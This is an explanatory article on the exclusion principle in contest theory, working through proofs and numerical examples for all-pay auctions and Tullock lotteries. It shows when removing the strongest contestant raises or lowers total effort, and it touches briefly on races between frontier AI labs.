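# The exclusion principle in contests: when removing the strongest contestant raises total effort

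## Contests, effort and the question of removing the strongest

According to the exclusion principle, a result in the economic theory of contests, barring the strongest contestant can raise total effort. Suppose three people compete for a prize that is worth 51, 16 and 15 to them. Whoever pays the most wins, and all three lose what they paid. Their predicted total spending is about 10.5. If the organiser excludes the contestant who values the prize at 51, the predicted total rises to about 14.5, or 38 percent more. Fehr and Schmid (2017) chose these valuations for a laboratory experiment and calculated both totals in *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*. The proofs are in the next section.

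Excluding the strongest contestant gives the organiser a closer competition. A contestant who could spend up to 16 has poor prospects against one who could spend up to 51 and often does best to stay out, so the favourite has little need to spend. When the two limits are 16 and 15, neither contestant can expect to win with little effort. The principle comes from Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, attribute the gain to "more intense rivalry among the remaining bidders".

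### What a contest is

A contest is a competition in which no side gets back what it spends, even if it wins. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests, where people fight over who will own something, from markets, where they exchange what they already own. His examples include lawsuits, wars, election advertising, grant applications and bids to host the Olympic Games.

A contestant's effort, or bid, written x, is what it puts into the contest, such as money, hours or soldiers. The contestant commits it before anyone knows who has won and cannot take it back afterwards. For example, the losing side in a lawsuit still owes its lawyers, and a city that fails to get the Games has already paid for its plans. Losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money, but contestants give up their full bids whether they win or lose, so weak contestants have a good reason to hold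 back.

A contestant's valuation, or strength, is the most effort it would put in for a guaranteed win. With three contestants, the valuations are v1 > v2 > v3. The contestant with valuation v1 is the leader, and those who remain if the leader is removed are the survivors. The winner's net gain is its valuation minus its effort, and a loser's is minus its effort.

Some rule has to turn efforts into chances of winning, and two rules dominate the literature. In an all-pay auction the highest effort wins with certainty, by however small a margin, and chance settles only ties. In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, more effort buys a better chance but no guarantee. A contestant's chance is its effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of everybody's efforts raised to the same power:

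chance of winning for contestant i = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The power r measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. It is low when luck or a judge's whim affects the result. Suppose one contestant puts in 3 and the other 1. At r = 0 effort has no effect, and each has an even chance. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which the first contestant holds three of the four tickets and wins 75 percent of the time. The first contestant's chance rises to 90 percent at r = 2 and above 99 percent at r = 5. As r grows without limit, the larger effort becomes certain to win. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the all-pay auction is therefore the extreme case of the Tullock contest.

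### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

Economists predict effort by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. In a simple example, two contestants each value the prize at 10.

Under the raffle rule (r = 1), each of them puts in 2.5. A contestant that matches its rival's 2.5 wins half the time and nets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 on average. Raising its effort to 4 would net about 2.15, and cutting it to 1 would net about 1.86, so neither contestant wants to change its effort.

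Under the all-pay rule no such resting point exists. If both contestants put in 4, either could put in 4.01 and turn an even chance into a certain win. The same is true at 5, 6 and higher, until effort is so close to 10 that winning gains almost nothing and one side does better to put in nothing. The other side can then win with a tiny effort, which gives the first a reason to compete again. A contestant whose rival can predict its effort will either lose narrowly or put in more than it needed to win.

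Each contestant can instead use a mixed strategy, drawing its effort at random from a fixed distribution. In this example, each is equally likely to draw any amount between 0 and 10. Against such a rival, an effort of x in that range wins with probability x/10. The expected prize is then 10 × x/10 = x, which equals the cost of the effort, so the contestant breaks even on average whatever amount in the range it chooses. Any effort above 10 is certain to lose money. Neither contestant can do better by abandoning the random draw, so the pair of draws is an equilibrium.

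Each contestant then puts in 5 on average, so the expected total is 10, the full value of the prize. The total in a single round can be anywhere from 0 to 20. "Total effort" in this theory always means the average total over such rounds.

A third contestant who also values the prize at 10 does not change that total. Baye and colleagues prove that when several contestants share the highest valuation, their expected efforts sum to that valuation, however many of them there are. Total effort in the all-pay auction therefore depends little on the number of contestants. Inequality between the highest valuations lowers it, and removing the leader is one way to eliminate that inequality.

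### Strength as desire and strength as ability

A contestant may have a valuation of 51 against a rival's 16 because it wants the prize more or because effort costs it less. Baye and colleagues (1996) show why the theory can treat the two cases alike. If the prize is worth U to a contestant and each unit of effort costs it c, then a contestant who exerts effort x gets U − cx if it wins and −cx if it loses. Dividing both payoffs by c gives U/c − x and −x. Since c is positive, the division preserves the order of the payoffs and does not change which effort is best. The contestant therefore behaves as if effort cost 1 per unit and the prize were worth U/c, which is its valuation.

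For instance, two firms compete for a patent worth 100 to either of them. One pays 2 per unit of effort, because it has better engineers or cheaper equipment, and the other pays 5. Dividing the patent's value by each firm's cost per unit gives valuations of 50 and 20. Corchón uses the same kind of rescaling for Tullock contests, dividing by the value of the prize to turn differences in what contestants stand to win into differences in cost.

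The equivalence holds only when the cost per unit of effort is constant, and it applies only to behaviour. Measuring the resources a contest uses still requires the original costs, because ten units of effort cost the first firm 20 and the second firm 50.

### The politician's short list

The principle began as an answer to questions about politics. Politicians often announce that they have narrowed the candidates for a favour to a slate of finalists. In *Rigging The Lobbying Process*, the working paper behind the 1993 article, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1991) asked why politicians do this, whether the slate holds the best candidates, and whether the best candidate always wins. They took what they called a "perhaps overly jaded" view that people in power award prizes out of self-interest.

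A politician who could legally sell a favour would hold an ordinary auction. Because the law forbids this, lobbyists make campaign contributions in advance instead. Baye and colleagues argue in their 1993 article that the politician cannot refund the losers, since doing so would make it obvious that the favour was for sale. All the lobbyists pay and only one benefits, so lobbying is an all-pay auction in which the total effort is the politician's income. If that total rises when the strongest lobbyist is excluded, a politician who wants money will exclude that lobbyist. The finalists may then be the wrong ones, because they do not include the lobbyist who valued the favour most.

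Gale and Stegeman accept the algebra but doubt that it explains short lists. The result depends on the politician giving the prize to the highest bidder, and they construct another rule under which excluding the strongest never pays. They also suggest that short lists may exist because a rough first screening saves the decision-maker's time and spares hopeless candidates the expense of a full bid. They did not work this idea out, but it is hard to dismiss, because a short list drawn up to save time looks from outside much like one drawn up to raise money. The theorem establishes that a greedy politician could profit from dropping the favourite, but whether any politician has reasoned this way is an empirical question.

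The politician in the story wants spending to be high, while critics of rent-seeking (spending that aims to capture wealth rather than create it) want it to be low. Corchón distinguishes contests by what the effort produces. A planner who cares about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a contest in research and development. The theorem is therefore relevant whether the goal is more effort or less. A sales manager or research funder may learn from it that leaving out the star could get more work from everyone else. Someone who fears a race between AI developers has to ask whether stopping the front-runner would increase the total effort put into the race.

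Even in lobbying, higher spending can come with lower social waste. Baye and colleagues' 1996 article ends with an example in which several producers lobby for the monopoly of a public utility, against a consumer group that wants low prices. The consumers value winning more than the producers do, because under a monopoly they would lose the monopoly's profit plus the benefit of the purchases that high prices prevent. Since the producers are equally strong, there can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose that part of the lobbying money is a transfer to the regulator and only the rest is waste. Then the equilibrium with the most lobbying, in which a single producer competes against the consumers, also has the least expected social waste, because the consumers spend more in it and win more often. If all the lobbying is waste, the extra spending offsets the gain from the consumers winning more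 often, and every equilibrium is equally wasteful.

### Four outcomes

The claim that rivals would "race harder" without the leader can mean at least four things, which do not always rise and fall together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the model in which it is easiest to see how each relates to AI. The contestants are frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

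Total effort is the expected sum of all contestants' efforts, which rises from 10.5 to 14.5 in the opening example. It matters for an AI race because, if a catastrophe can start at any lab, each lab's effort adds to a danger they all share.

When the leader is removed in the opening example, the two weaker contestants raise their combined effort from about 2.5 to 14.5, and total effort rises from 10.5 to 14.5. If the leader was contributing a large amount, however, total effort can fall even when the survivors work harder. How much an AI developer achieves by stopping alone depends on how its remaining rivals respond. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

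Highest effort is the expected size of the largest single effort, and it can change while total effort stays the same. With two equal contestants who value the prize at 10, the larger effort averages about 6.7. With three who all follow the same mixed strategy, the largest averages 6, though total effort averages 10 in both cases. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) treats highest and total effort as separate aims for an organiser. It proves that in its setting, where contestants differ in ability, a winner-take-all contest between just two of them maximises expected highest effort. In an AI race, the developer that exerts the most effort is likely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability, so the highest effort bears on how soon that capability exists.

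Resource cost is the total cost of the contestants' efforts, as a share of a prize that they all value equally. It differs from total effort when stronger contestants are stronger because their effort costs them less. In the example of the two firms and their patent worth 100, if ten units of effort come from the second firm instead of the first, total effort is the same, but its cost rises from 20 percent of the prize to 50 percent. This matters for an AI race because resources used up in the race are unavailable for making the systems safe, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would probably draw both time and resources away from safety research.

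## The proof in the all-pay auction

The exclusion principle comes from applying a formula for the average bids of two unequal contestants, once with the leader in the contest and once without. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, worked out the equilibrium behind the formula to explain why so few parties compete for political influence, and why those few spend so little relative to what the favour is worth to them. Baye and colleagues gave a rigorous proof in a 1990 working paper, and their 1993 article on lobbying drew the conclusion about exclusion. Gale and Stegeman, and Fehr and Schmid, restate that conclusion.

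The proof assumes three contestants with valuations v1 > v2 > v3, which all of them know. They bid simultaneously, face no limit on their bids and care only about their average net gain. The examples use valuations of 51, 16 and 15 unless stated otherwise.

### Why no fixed bid is stable

Fixed bids cannot form an equilibrium here, for the same reason as with two equal contestants. A loser would drop its bid to zero, the winner would then cut its own to almost nothing, and a rival could take the prize by bidding slightly more. The contestants therefore have to randomise.

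The rest of the proof relies on the fact that a contestant who randomises must earn the same average payoff from every bid they use. If one bid earned more than another, the contestant would stop making the worse one.

### What each contestant earns

Baye and colleagues find the payoffs before the bids. The second contestant never bids more than 16, because a higher bid would lose money even if it won, and for the same reason the third never bids more than 15. The leader can therefore be certain of winning by bidding slightly above 16. This guarantees the leader a payoff of almost 51 − 16 = 35, so no equilibrium can give the leader less than 35.

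The leader must earn 35 on average even from its smallest bids, and the proof shows that these bids reach down to zero. A penny bid can earn that much only if it wins often, so both rivals must bid exactly zero some of the time.

The leader never bids zero. If all three contestants sometimes bid zero, each could gain by bidding a penny instead and winning outright whenever the other two bid zero. So at least one contestant always bids more than zero, and it has to be the leader, because both rivals sometimes bid zero. When a rival bids zero, it loses and earns nothing. Every other bid the rival uses must earn the same on average, so the second and third contestants both have an average payoff of zero.

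The second contestant's zero payoff also determines the highest bid. If nobody ever bid more than 14, the second contestant could bid 14.01, win every time and keep almost 2, so bids must run up to v2. A leader that bids v2 is sure to win, so its payoff is exactly v1 − v2.

### Why the third contestant stays out

Suppose the third contestant sometimes bid more than zero, up to some maximum m. A bid of m would win only when the leader and the second contestant both bid less. If the second contestant bid m, it would have to beat only the leader, because the third never bids above m. The second contestant would therefore have at least as good a chance of winning, and it values the prize more. If the third broke even at m, the second would profit from bidding m, which contradicts its payoff of zero. So the third contestant always bids zero.

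In the example, a bid of 8 by the third contestant would beat the leader half the time, the second contestant 84 percent of the time, and both 42 percent of the time. With a prize worth 15, that chance of winning is worth about 6.3, so the bid would lose about 1.7 on average.

### How the other two bid

The second contestant must break even on every bid x between 0 and v2. Its expected prize is v2 multiplied by the chance that the leader bids less than x, and this has to equal x:

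chance that the leader bids less than x = x / v2

The leader is therefore equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and v2, and its average bid is v2/2.

The leader must net v1 − v2 from each of its own bids. Its expected prize is v1 multiplied by the chance that the second contestant bids less than x, so that chance has to satisfy v1 × chance − x = v1 − v2, which gives

chance that the second contestant bids less than x = 1 − v2/v1 + x/v1

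At x = 0 this equals 1 − v2/v1, which is the probability that the second contestant stays out. With valuations of 51 and 16 it is 35/51, or 69 percent. In the remaining 31 percent of rounds the second contestant is equally likely to bid any amount up to 16. (The wording of one theorem in the 1990 paper assigns the zero bids to the leader, but the formulas next to it and the lemmas before it give them to the second contestant.)

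We can check that the leader is indifferent between bids. If it bids 4, it wins with probability 39/51 and nets 39 − 4 = 35. If it bids 12, it wins with probability 47/51 and nets 47 − 12 = 35.

The leader's bids depend on the second contestant's valuation, not on the leader's own. With a valuation of 1,000, the leader would still bid 8 on average, but the second contestant would stay out 98 percent of the time. A stronger leader lowers total effort only by making the second contestant stay out more often.

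### The exclusion condition

When the second contestant bids at all, its average bid is v2/2, the same as the leader's. It does so with probability v2/v1, so its expected bid is v2²/(2·v1). Adding the leader's v2/2 gives

total effort = (1 + v2/v1) · v2/2

This is always less than v2, however much the leader values the prize.

When the leader is gone, the second contestant becomes the favourite and the third becomes the underdog. The same formula applies with each valuation moved down one place, so the total becomes (1 + v3/v2) · v3/2. Excluding the leader raises total effort when

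(1 + v2/v1) · v2/2 < (1 + v3/v2) · v3/2

Two ratios make the condition easier to read. Let a = v2/v1 measure how close the second contestant is to the leader, and let b = v3/v2 measure how close the third is to the second. Dividing both sides by v2/2 gives 1 + a < b(1 + b), or

a < b² + b − 1

Exclusion raises total effort only if the leader is far enough ahead and the two contestants behind it are close enough together. If the third contestant is 90 percent as strong as the second, exclusion raises the total whenever a is below 0.71. At 80 percent the limit on a falls to 0.44, and at 70 percent to 0.19. The limit reaches zero when b is about 0.618, where b² + b = 1, and below that point removing the leader cannot raise the total, however dominant the leader is.

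If the two strongest contestants are equal, a is 1 and the condition fails for every b below 1. Gale and Stegeman note that a seller who awards the prize to the highest bidder should let both compete, since their expected bids already add up to their shared valuation.

Excluding the leader can never double total effort. The total before removal exceeds v2/2, because the leader alone contributes that much, and the total after removal cannot exceed v3, which is at most v2. The possible loss is far larger, because the total falls almost to zero when the third contestant is very weak.

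### Three examples

The table applies the formulas to the valuations 51, 16 and 15.

| Contestant | Valuation | Expected bid with the leader | Expected bid without the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 51 | 8.00 | none |
| Second | 16 | 2.51 | 7.50 |
| Third | 15 | 0.00 | 7.03 |
| Total | | 10.51 | 14.53 |

Removing the leader eliminates 8.00 of effort. The second contestant adds 4.99 and the third adds 7.03, so total effort rises by 4.02. More than half of the added effort comes from the third contestant, who did not compete while the leader was present.

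Fehr and Schmid also used a leader with a valuation of 30 in their experiment and kept the others at 16 and 15. The leader's expected bid is again 8, but the second contestant now bids 4.27 on average, because it stays out less often. Removing the leader raises the expected total from 12.27 to 14.53, or by 18 percent. With these rivals, removal raises the total whenever the leader's valuation is above about 19.6. If the leader's valuation were 17, removal would lower the total from 15.53 to 14.53.

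With valuations of 16, 16 and 5, removing one of the two strongest contestants lowers total effort. When both compete, they bid 8 each on average, for a total of 16. If one is removed, the other faces only a rival that will never bid more than 5, so it bids 2.5 on average. The weak contestant bids 0.78 on average, and the total falls to 3.28.

Exclusion can leave the contestants much worse off even when it benefits the organiser. In the first example, their combined net gain is 35 with the leader present, all of which goes to the leader. Without the leader, it is 16 − 15 = 1. If the valuations measure how much each contestant wants the prize, the organiser collects 4 more while the contestants lose 34. The loss exceeds the gain because the prize usually went to a contestant that values it at 51, and after the exclusion it goes to one that values it at 16 or 15.

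### Choosing a short list from a longer field

A politician who can choose any group of finalists may have many more than three candidates. Gale and Stegeman model this with a seller who first picks a pool of bidders and then takes their bids. When the highest bid wins, only the two strongest members of the pool bid. If their valuations are x1 and x2, total effort is (x1 + x2) · x2/(2·x1).

This expression falls as x1 rises, so the best partner for any given second member of the pool is the contestant ranked immediately above it. The best short list is therefore a pair of neighbours in the ranking. Adding contestants strictly weaker than both changes nothing, because they will bid zero.

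With n contestants, the organiser has to compare only n − 1 pairs. The organiser should exclude contestants only from the top, because removing the second contestant while keeping the leader would match the leader with a weaker rival and lower total effort.

Looking only at the leader can give the wrong answer in a longer field. Take valuations of 500, 100, 65 and 64:

| Strongest two finalists | Total effort |
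|---|---|
| 500 and 100 | 60.0 |
| 100 and 65 | 53.6 |
| 65 and 64 | 63.5 |

Removing only the leader lowers total spending, because the contestant at 100 then dominates the one at 65, but removing the top two raises it. An organiser who stopped when the first exclusion reduced spending would miss this gain.

Gale and Stegeman point out that the organiser usually needs to know every contestant's valuation to choose the best pool. A politician who misjudges how close the challengers are can lose a favourite's contribution and get little in return, as in the case of 16, 16 and 5.

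### The other three outcomes

Baye and colleagues stated the exclusion principle for a politician's total revenue. The results below for survivors' effort, highest effort and resource cost are new calculations from the same equilibrium bids and do not come from their article.

**Survivors' effort.** Before removal the third contestant bids nothing, so the survivors' effort is the second contestant's expected bid, a · v2/2. After removal it is the whole of the new total, b(1 + b) · v2/2. It rises when

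a < b² + b

This is the total-effort condition without the −1, because the leader's lost bid is no longer subtracted from the gain. It is much easier to satisfy. Whenever b is above 0.618, the survivors work harder, however small the leader's advantage was.

Survivors can also work harder while total effort falls. With valuations of 100, 50 and 25, their combined effort rises from 12.5 to 18.75, but the total is cut in half, from 37.5 to 18.75. An observer who saw only the rivals would report a fiercer contest. (Tullock contests can produce the same combination.)

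Excluding the leader raises the second contestant's expected bid only if b is greater than a, meaning that the third contestant is proportionally closer to the second than the second is to the leader. At 100, 50 and 25 the two ratios are equal, so the second contestant's expected bid is 12.5 both before and after the exclusion, and only the third bids more.

**Highest effort.** With the leader present, the second contestant stays out with probability 1 − a. The highest bid is then the leader's, which averages v2/2. With probability a both of them bid, each equally likely to choose any amount up to v2, and the larger of two such bids averages two thirds of v2. Combining the two cases gives

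expected highest effort = (1 − a) · v2/2 + a · 2v2/3 = v2 · (1/2 + a/6)

After the strongest contestant is removed, the expected highest effort is v3 · (1/2 + b/6), where b = v3/v2. With valuations of 51, 16 and 15, removal raises it by 11 percent, from 8.84 to 9.84, while expected total effort rises by 38 percent. Removal makes it much more likely that two contestants submit positive bids, which raises the sum of the bids more than the largest bid.

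Removing the leader raises the expected highest effort when a < b² + 3b − 3, which requires b to be above about 0.79. Total effort can therefore rise while the expected highest effort falls. With valuations of 100, 20 and 15, removing the leader raises total effort from 12 to 13.1 but lowers the expected highest effort from 10.7 to 9.4. This would suit a sales manager who wants the most total work from a team, but not a research funder who wants the best single result.

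Suppose the contestants value the prize equally but differ in their cost per unit of effort. A contestant's valuation v is then the prize divided by that cost, so a bid of x costs the contestant x/v of the prize. The leader's average bid of 8 costs 8/51, or 15.7 percent of the prize. The second contestant's average bid of 2.51 costs 2.51/16, which is also 15.7 percent. The total resource cost is 31 percent of the prize.

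In general, each of the two spends a/2 of the prize, so the resource cost before removal is a. After removal it is b. In the main example, the cost rises from 31 to 94 percent of the prize, while total effort rises by only 38 percent. Most of the increase in cost comes from replacing the leader's effort with effort that costs more per unit, because a unit costs the second contestant more than three times what it costs the leader.

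Resource cost rises whenever b is greater than a. With the same valuations, the result can therefore be a modest gain in effort or a threefold rise in waste, depending on whether contestants are strong because they want the prize more or because they produce effort more easily.

The table compares the four outcomes across the three examples. Each entry gives the value before removal, followed by the value after.

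| Outcome | Rises when | 51, 16, 15 | 30, 16, 15 | 16, 16, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | a < b² + 3b − 3 | 8.84 to 9.84 | 9.42 to 9.84 | 10.67 to 2.76 |
| Total effort | a < b² + b − 1 | 10.51 to 14.53 | 12.27 to 14.53 | 16 to 3.28 |
| Resource cost | a < b | 31% to 94% | 53% to 94% | 100% to 31% |
| Survivors' effort | a < b² + b | 2.51 to 14.53 | 4.27 to 14.53 | 8 to 3.28 |

For any b below 1, the limits on a loosen from the top row to the bottom. So if the highest effort rises, the other three outcomes must rise as well, but the reverse does not hold. Greater effort by the survivors is the weakest of the four signs that the contest as a whole has intensified.

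### When the second and third contestants are equal

The proof that the third contestant stays out works only if that contestant is strictly weaker than the second. If v2 = v3, the argument fails and the contest has infinitely many equilibria, which earlier writers had missed. Baye and colleagues corrected Hillman's claim that only two contestants would bid in a tie, and suggested that ties may help explain why an incumbent in a presidential campaign typically faces more than two challengers.

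Baye and colleagues describe the full set of equilibria in their 1996 article. In all of them, the leader still earns v1 − v2, the others earn zero, and the probability that all the tied contestants bid zero at once is 1 − v2/v1. The equilibria differ in how the tied contestants share the bidding. One may stay out, both may follow the same mixed strategy, or one may bid either zero or above some minimum.

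Total effort depends on which of these happens, because the leader's average bid changes:

total effort = a · v2 + (1 − a) · (the leader's expected bid)

The leader bids most when it has only one active rival. A second active rival makes winning harder for the first, so the leader can bid less and still leave neither rival a profit. Total effort is therefore highest when one of the tied contestants stays out and lowest when the tied contestants all bid alike. With valuations of 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.75 in the first case and about 0.72 in the second.

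The exclusion principle still holds when the second and third contestants tie. In this example, removing the leader leaves two equal contestants whose expected bids add up to 1, which is more than the total in any equilibrium with the leader present. Removing the leader always raises the total in such a tie, because the total is below v2 before the removal and exactly v2 after it.

A tie further down the ranking makes the gain from exclusion uncertain. Suppose a fourth contestant, also with a valuation of 15, joins the main example. With the leader present, total effort stays at 10.51. Once the leader is excluded, the contestant at 16 faces two equal rivals, and the formula gives a total between 14.40 and 14.53, depending on the equilibrium. This range is too narrow to affect the organiser's decision. It is harder to explain how the contestants would settle on one equilibrium. Baye and colleagues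 admitted in 1990 that it was unclear how rational players should play such a game, "let alone how real-life players do", and left the question to experiments.

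## Tullock contests: the total falls while survivors may work harder

In a Tullock contest, which awards the prize by raffle rather than to the highest bidder, removing the leader always lowers total effort. With valuations of 51, 16 and 15, the total falls from 13.44 to 7.74, whereas in the all-pay auction it rises. The two survivors' combined effort increases from 3.54 to 7.74, but this doesn't make up for the loss of the leader's 9.90.

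### The equilibrium with unequal valuations

In a lottery, which is a Tullock contest with r = 1, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the effort. Write X for total effort and p for a contestant's chance, so that p = x/X. A small extra unit of effort raises that chance by (1 − p)/X. The contestant keeps adding effort until the extra chance, multiplied by its valuation, is worth exactly what the unit costs, which happens when v(1 − p)/X = 1. Rearranging gives

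p = 1 − X/v

For a contestant whose valuation is X or less, this formula gives a chance of zero or below, so that contestant puts in nothing. Everyone with v > X takes part. The chances of the m active contestants must add up to 1, which means that m − X · Σ(1/v) = 1, and therefore

X = (m − 1) / Σ(1/v)

where the sum runs over the active contestants. Each of them puts in X(1 − X/v).

The two strongest contestants are active, and each contestant ranked below them joins if its valuation exceeds the total effort that those above it would produce on their own. The contestants with valuations of 51 and 16 would produce 12.18 on their own. The third contestant's valuation of 15 is higher, so it joins and the total becomes 2/(1/51 + 1/16 + 1/15) = 13.44.

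| Valuation | Effort with the leader | Chance of winning | Effort without the leader | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 9.90 | 74% | none | none |
| 16 | 2.15 | 16% | 4.00 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.40 | 10% | 3.75 | 48% |
| Total | 13.44 | | 7.74 | |

Nobody randomises in this equilibrium. The third contestant always bids zero in the all-pay auction while the leader is present, but takes part in the lottery because a small effort gives a small chance of winning.

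In the all-pay auction the leader's bids depend only on the second contestant's valuation, but in a lottery the leader's effort rises with its own valuation. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, studied two-player contests for a range of values of r and found that raising the favourite's valuation increases the favourite's effort and reduces the underdog's. Raising the underdog's valuation increases both. In a lottery between contestants who value the prize at 20 and 16, for example, the efforts are 4.94 and 3.95. If the favourite's valuation rises to 51, the efforts become 9.27 and 2.91, and the total rises from 8.89 to 12.18.

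### Why removal always lowers the total

Removing any active contestant lowers total effort, X, as long as at least two others remain. Before the removal, the survivors' chances of winning add up to less than 1, because the departing contestant also has a chance. Afterwards they add up to 1, so at least one survivor's chance must rise. Each chance equals 1 − X/v, or zero for a contestant who stays out, so it can rise only if X falls. The argument holds for any number of contestants, even if someone who had stayed out joins in after the removal.

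Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, characterised the lottery's unique equilibrium for any number of lobbyists with unequal valuations and showed that the exclusion principle does not apply to the lottery.

The result differs from the all-pay auction because evenly matched contestants exert less effort in a lottery. Two contestants with the same valuation exert total effort equal to that valuation in an all-pay auction, but only half of it in a lottery. If the leader is excluded from a three-person lottery, the two survivors can therefore produce at most v2/2, even if they are perfectly matched. The leader and the second contestant alone would have produced v1·v2/(v1 + v2), which is more than v2/2 whenever v1 is larger than v2.

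Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, studied the reverse case, adding a player to a lottery with unequal valuations. He found that rent dissipation increases, each existing player's chance of winning decreases, and an individual's spending can go either way. Rent dissipation usually means spending relative to the value of the prize. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, for example, dissipation is full when total spending equals that value. When valuations differ, there is no single value to compare spending with. Adding a contestant who values the prize at 51 to a contest between two who value it at 16 and 15 raises total effort from 7.74 to 13.44, but lowers total effort as a share of the highest valuation from 48 to 26 percent. Matros's result therefore holds for total effort but not for spending as a share of the highest valuation.

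Lower spending can leave the contestants worse off as a group. In the example, removing the leader cuts their combined net gain from 28.2 to 7.8, because the prize can no longer go to the one contestant who values it at 51. For this reason, *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* proposes a measure called contest efficiency, which accounts for how much the expected winner values the prize. This measure can rank two contests in the opposite order from rent dissipation. Both survivors gain from the removal, with the second contestant's expected net gain rising from 0.41 to 4.26 and the third's from 0.16 to 3.51. In the all-pay auction, the second contestant's expected net gain after the removal is only 1, and the third's is zero.

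### Which survivors work harder

Since X = v(1 − p), a contestant's effort can also be written as

x = v · p(1 − p)

A contestant therefore works hardest when its chance of winning is one half and eases off when it is nearly sure to win or lose. Removing a rival always raises the chance of winning for a survivor who was already active. A survivor who had little hope before works harder because the contest is now closer to even, while one who already had a good chance may ease off. A survivor increases its effort exactly when its chances before and after the removal add up to less than 1. For the contestant at 16, the sum is 0.16 + 0.52 = 0.68, so its effort rises.

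With valuations of 10, 10 and 1, removing one strong contestant makes the other reduce its effort. With both strong contestants present, each puts in 2.5, and the weak one stays out because its valuation is below the total of 5. If one strong contestant leaves, the weak one joins but puts in only 0.08. The remaining strong contestant cuts its effort to 0.83 and wins 91 percent of the time. Total effort falls 82 percent, from 5 to 0.91. Most of that fall is the departed contestant's 2.5, and the rest comes from the survivor working less against a weak rival.

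When three contestants each value the prize at 10, each puts in 2.22. If one leaves, the other two raise their efforts to 2.5 each, so the highest single effort rises while the total falls from 6.67 to 5. The rise is small and requires contestants of nearly equal strength. When one contestant dominates a lottery, the highest effort is the leader's own, and excluding the leader in the main example lowers it from 9.90 to 4.00.

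### Resources used up

Fang's theorem concerns the sum of the efforts. It does not settle what happens to the resources behind them if contestants are strong because effort costs them less. When the contestants all value the prize equally, an effort of x again costs a share x/v of it. In a lottery x/v equals p(1 − p), and adding this up over all contestants gives

resource cost = Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − Σp²

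This formula is a new calculation from the equilibrium above, not one of Fang's results. For two contestants it agrees with *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, where two participants of unequal ability compete for a common prize. Both spend the same amount, and they spend the most, a quarter of the prize each, when their abilities are equal. The formula also gives combined spending of half the prize when each has an even chance of winning.

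With valuations of 51, 16 and 15, the resource cost is 1 − (0.74² + 0.16² + 0.10²), or 42 percent of the prize, before the strongest contestant is removed, and 50 percent afterward. The resource cost rises even though total effort falls by 42 percent, because all the remaining effort comes from contestants with a higher cost per unit of effort.

If the two survivors are equally strong, removing the leader raises the contestants' total cost of effort only when the leader's chance of winning was above two thirds. This requires the leader to be more than 2.5 times as strong as either survivor.

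| Outcome | 51, 16, 15 | 10, 10, 1 | 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | 9.90 to 4.00 | 2.50 to 0.83 | 2.22 to 2.50 |
| Total effort | 13.44 to 7.74 | 5.00 to 0.91 | 6.67 to 5.00 |
| Resource cost | 42% to 50% | 50% to 17% | 67% to 50% |
| Survivors' effort | 3.54 to 7.74 | 2.50 to 0.91 | 4.44 to 5.00 |

Only total effort moves in the same direction in every column.

### Does inequality discourage effort at all?

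The usual explanation of the exclusion principle is that a strong favourite discourages the others and can then relax. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that this explanation has no robust theoretical foundation, at least for single-round contests. Their models have two players who know each other's strength and do not randomise, so they do not cover the all-pay auction. Whether inequality between the players lowers effort in these models depends on how strength enters the contest.

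In some models only relative strength matters, so two equal players exert the same effort however strong they both are. The lottery for a common prize is such a model when effort is measured by spending. Two equal players each spend a quarter of the prize, and any gap in ability makes both spend less. According to Drugov and Ryvkin, this is the only commonly used model, apart from mathematically equivalent versions, that fits the discouragement story exactly.

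Inequality can also raise total effort. In the leading counterexample, each player's output is effort plus luck, the prize is worth 1, and the cost of effort is half its square. The stronger player's effort is multiplied by t, where t ≥ 1, and the weaker player's is divided by t. Because effort is more productive for the stronger player, that player exerts t and the weaker one exerts 1/t. The total, t + 1/t, is lowest when the players are equal (t = 1).

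The example assumes that both players stay in the contest, but with the published numbers the weaker one would drop out. At a ratio of 1.1, the weaker player would exert effort worth 41 percent of the prize for a 12 percent chance of winning, and would do better to exert none. Doubling the range of luck fixes this problem. At a ratio of 1.3, the efforts are then 0.65 and 0.38, and neither player would gain by changing theirs. The total is 1.03, against 1.00 for equal players, so encouragement is possible, but here it raises the total by about 3 percent.

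In the other group of models, absolute strength matters as well, and the answer depends on what one holds constant while making the players less equal. Total effort in the two-player lottery with unequal valuations belongs to this group. It equals half the harmonic mean of the valuations, an average that lies closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average does. Starting from two contestants at 10, who produce a total of 5, one can make them unequal in several ways:

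| Valuations | What happens to the average | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | ordinary average stays at 10 | 3.75 |
| 15 and 7.5 | harmonic mean stays at 10 | 5.00 |
| 20 and 10 | both averages rise | 6.67 |

Greater inequality discourages effort if the ordinary average is held fixed, but encourages it if only the favourite is made stronger. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that, in every model whose total effort depends on a mean of this general family, one way of increasing inequality lowers total effort and another raises it.

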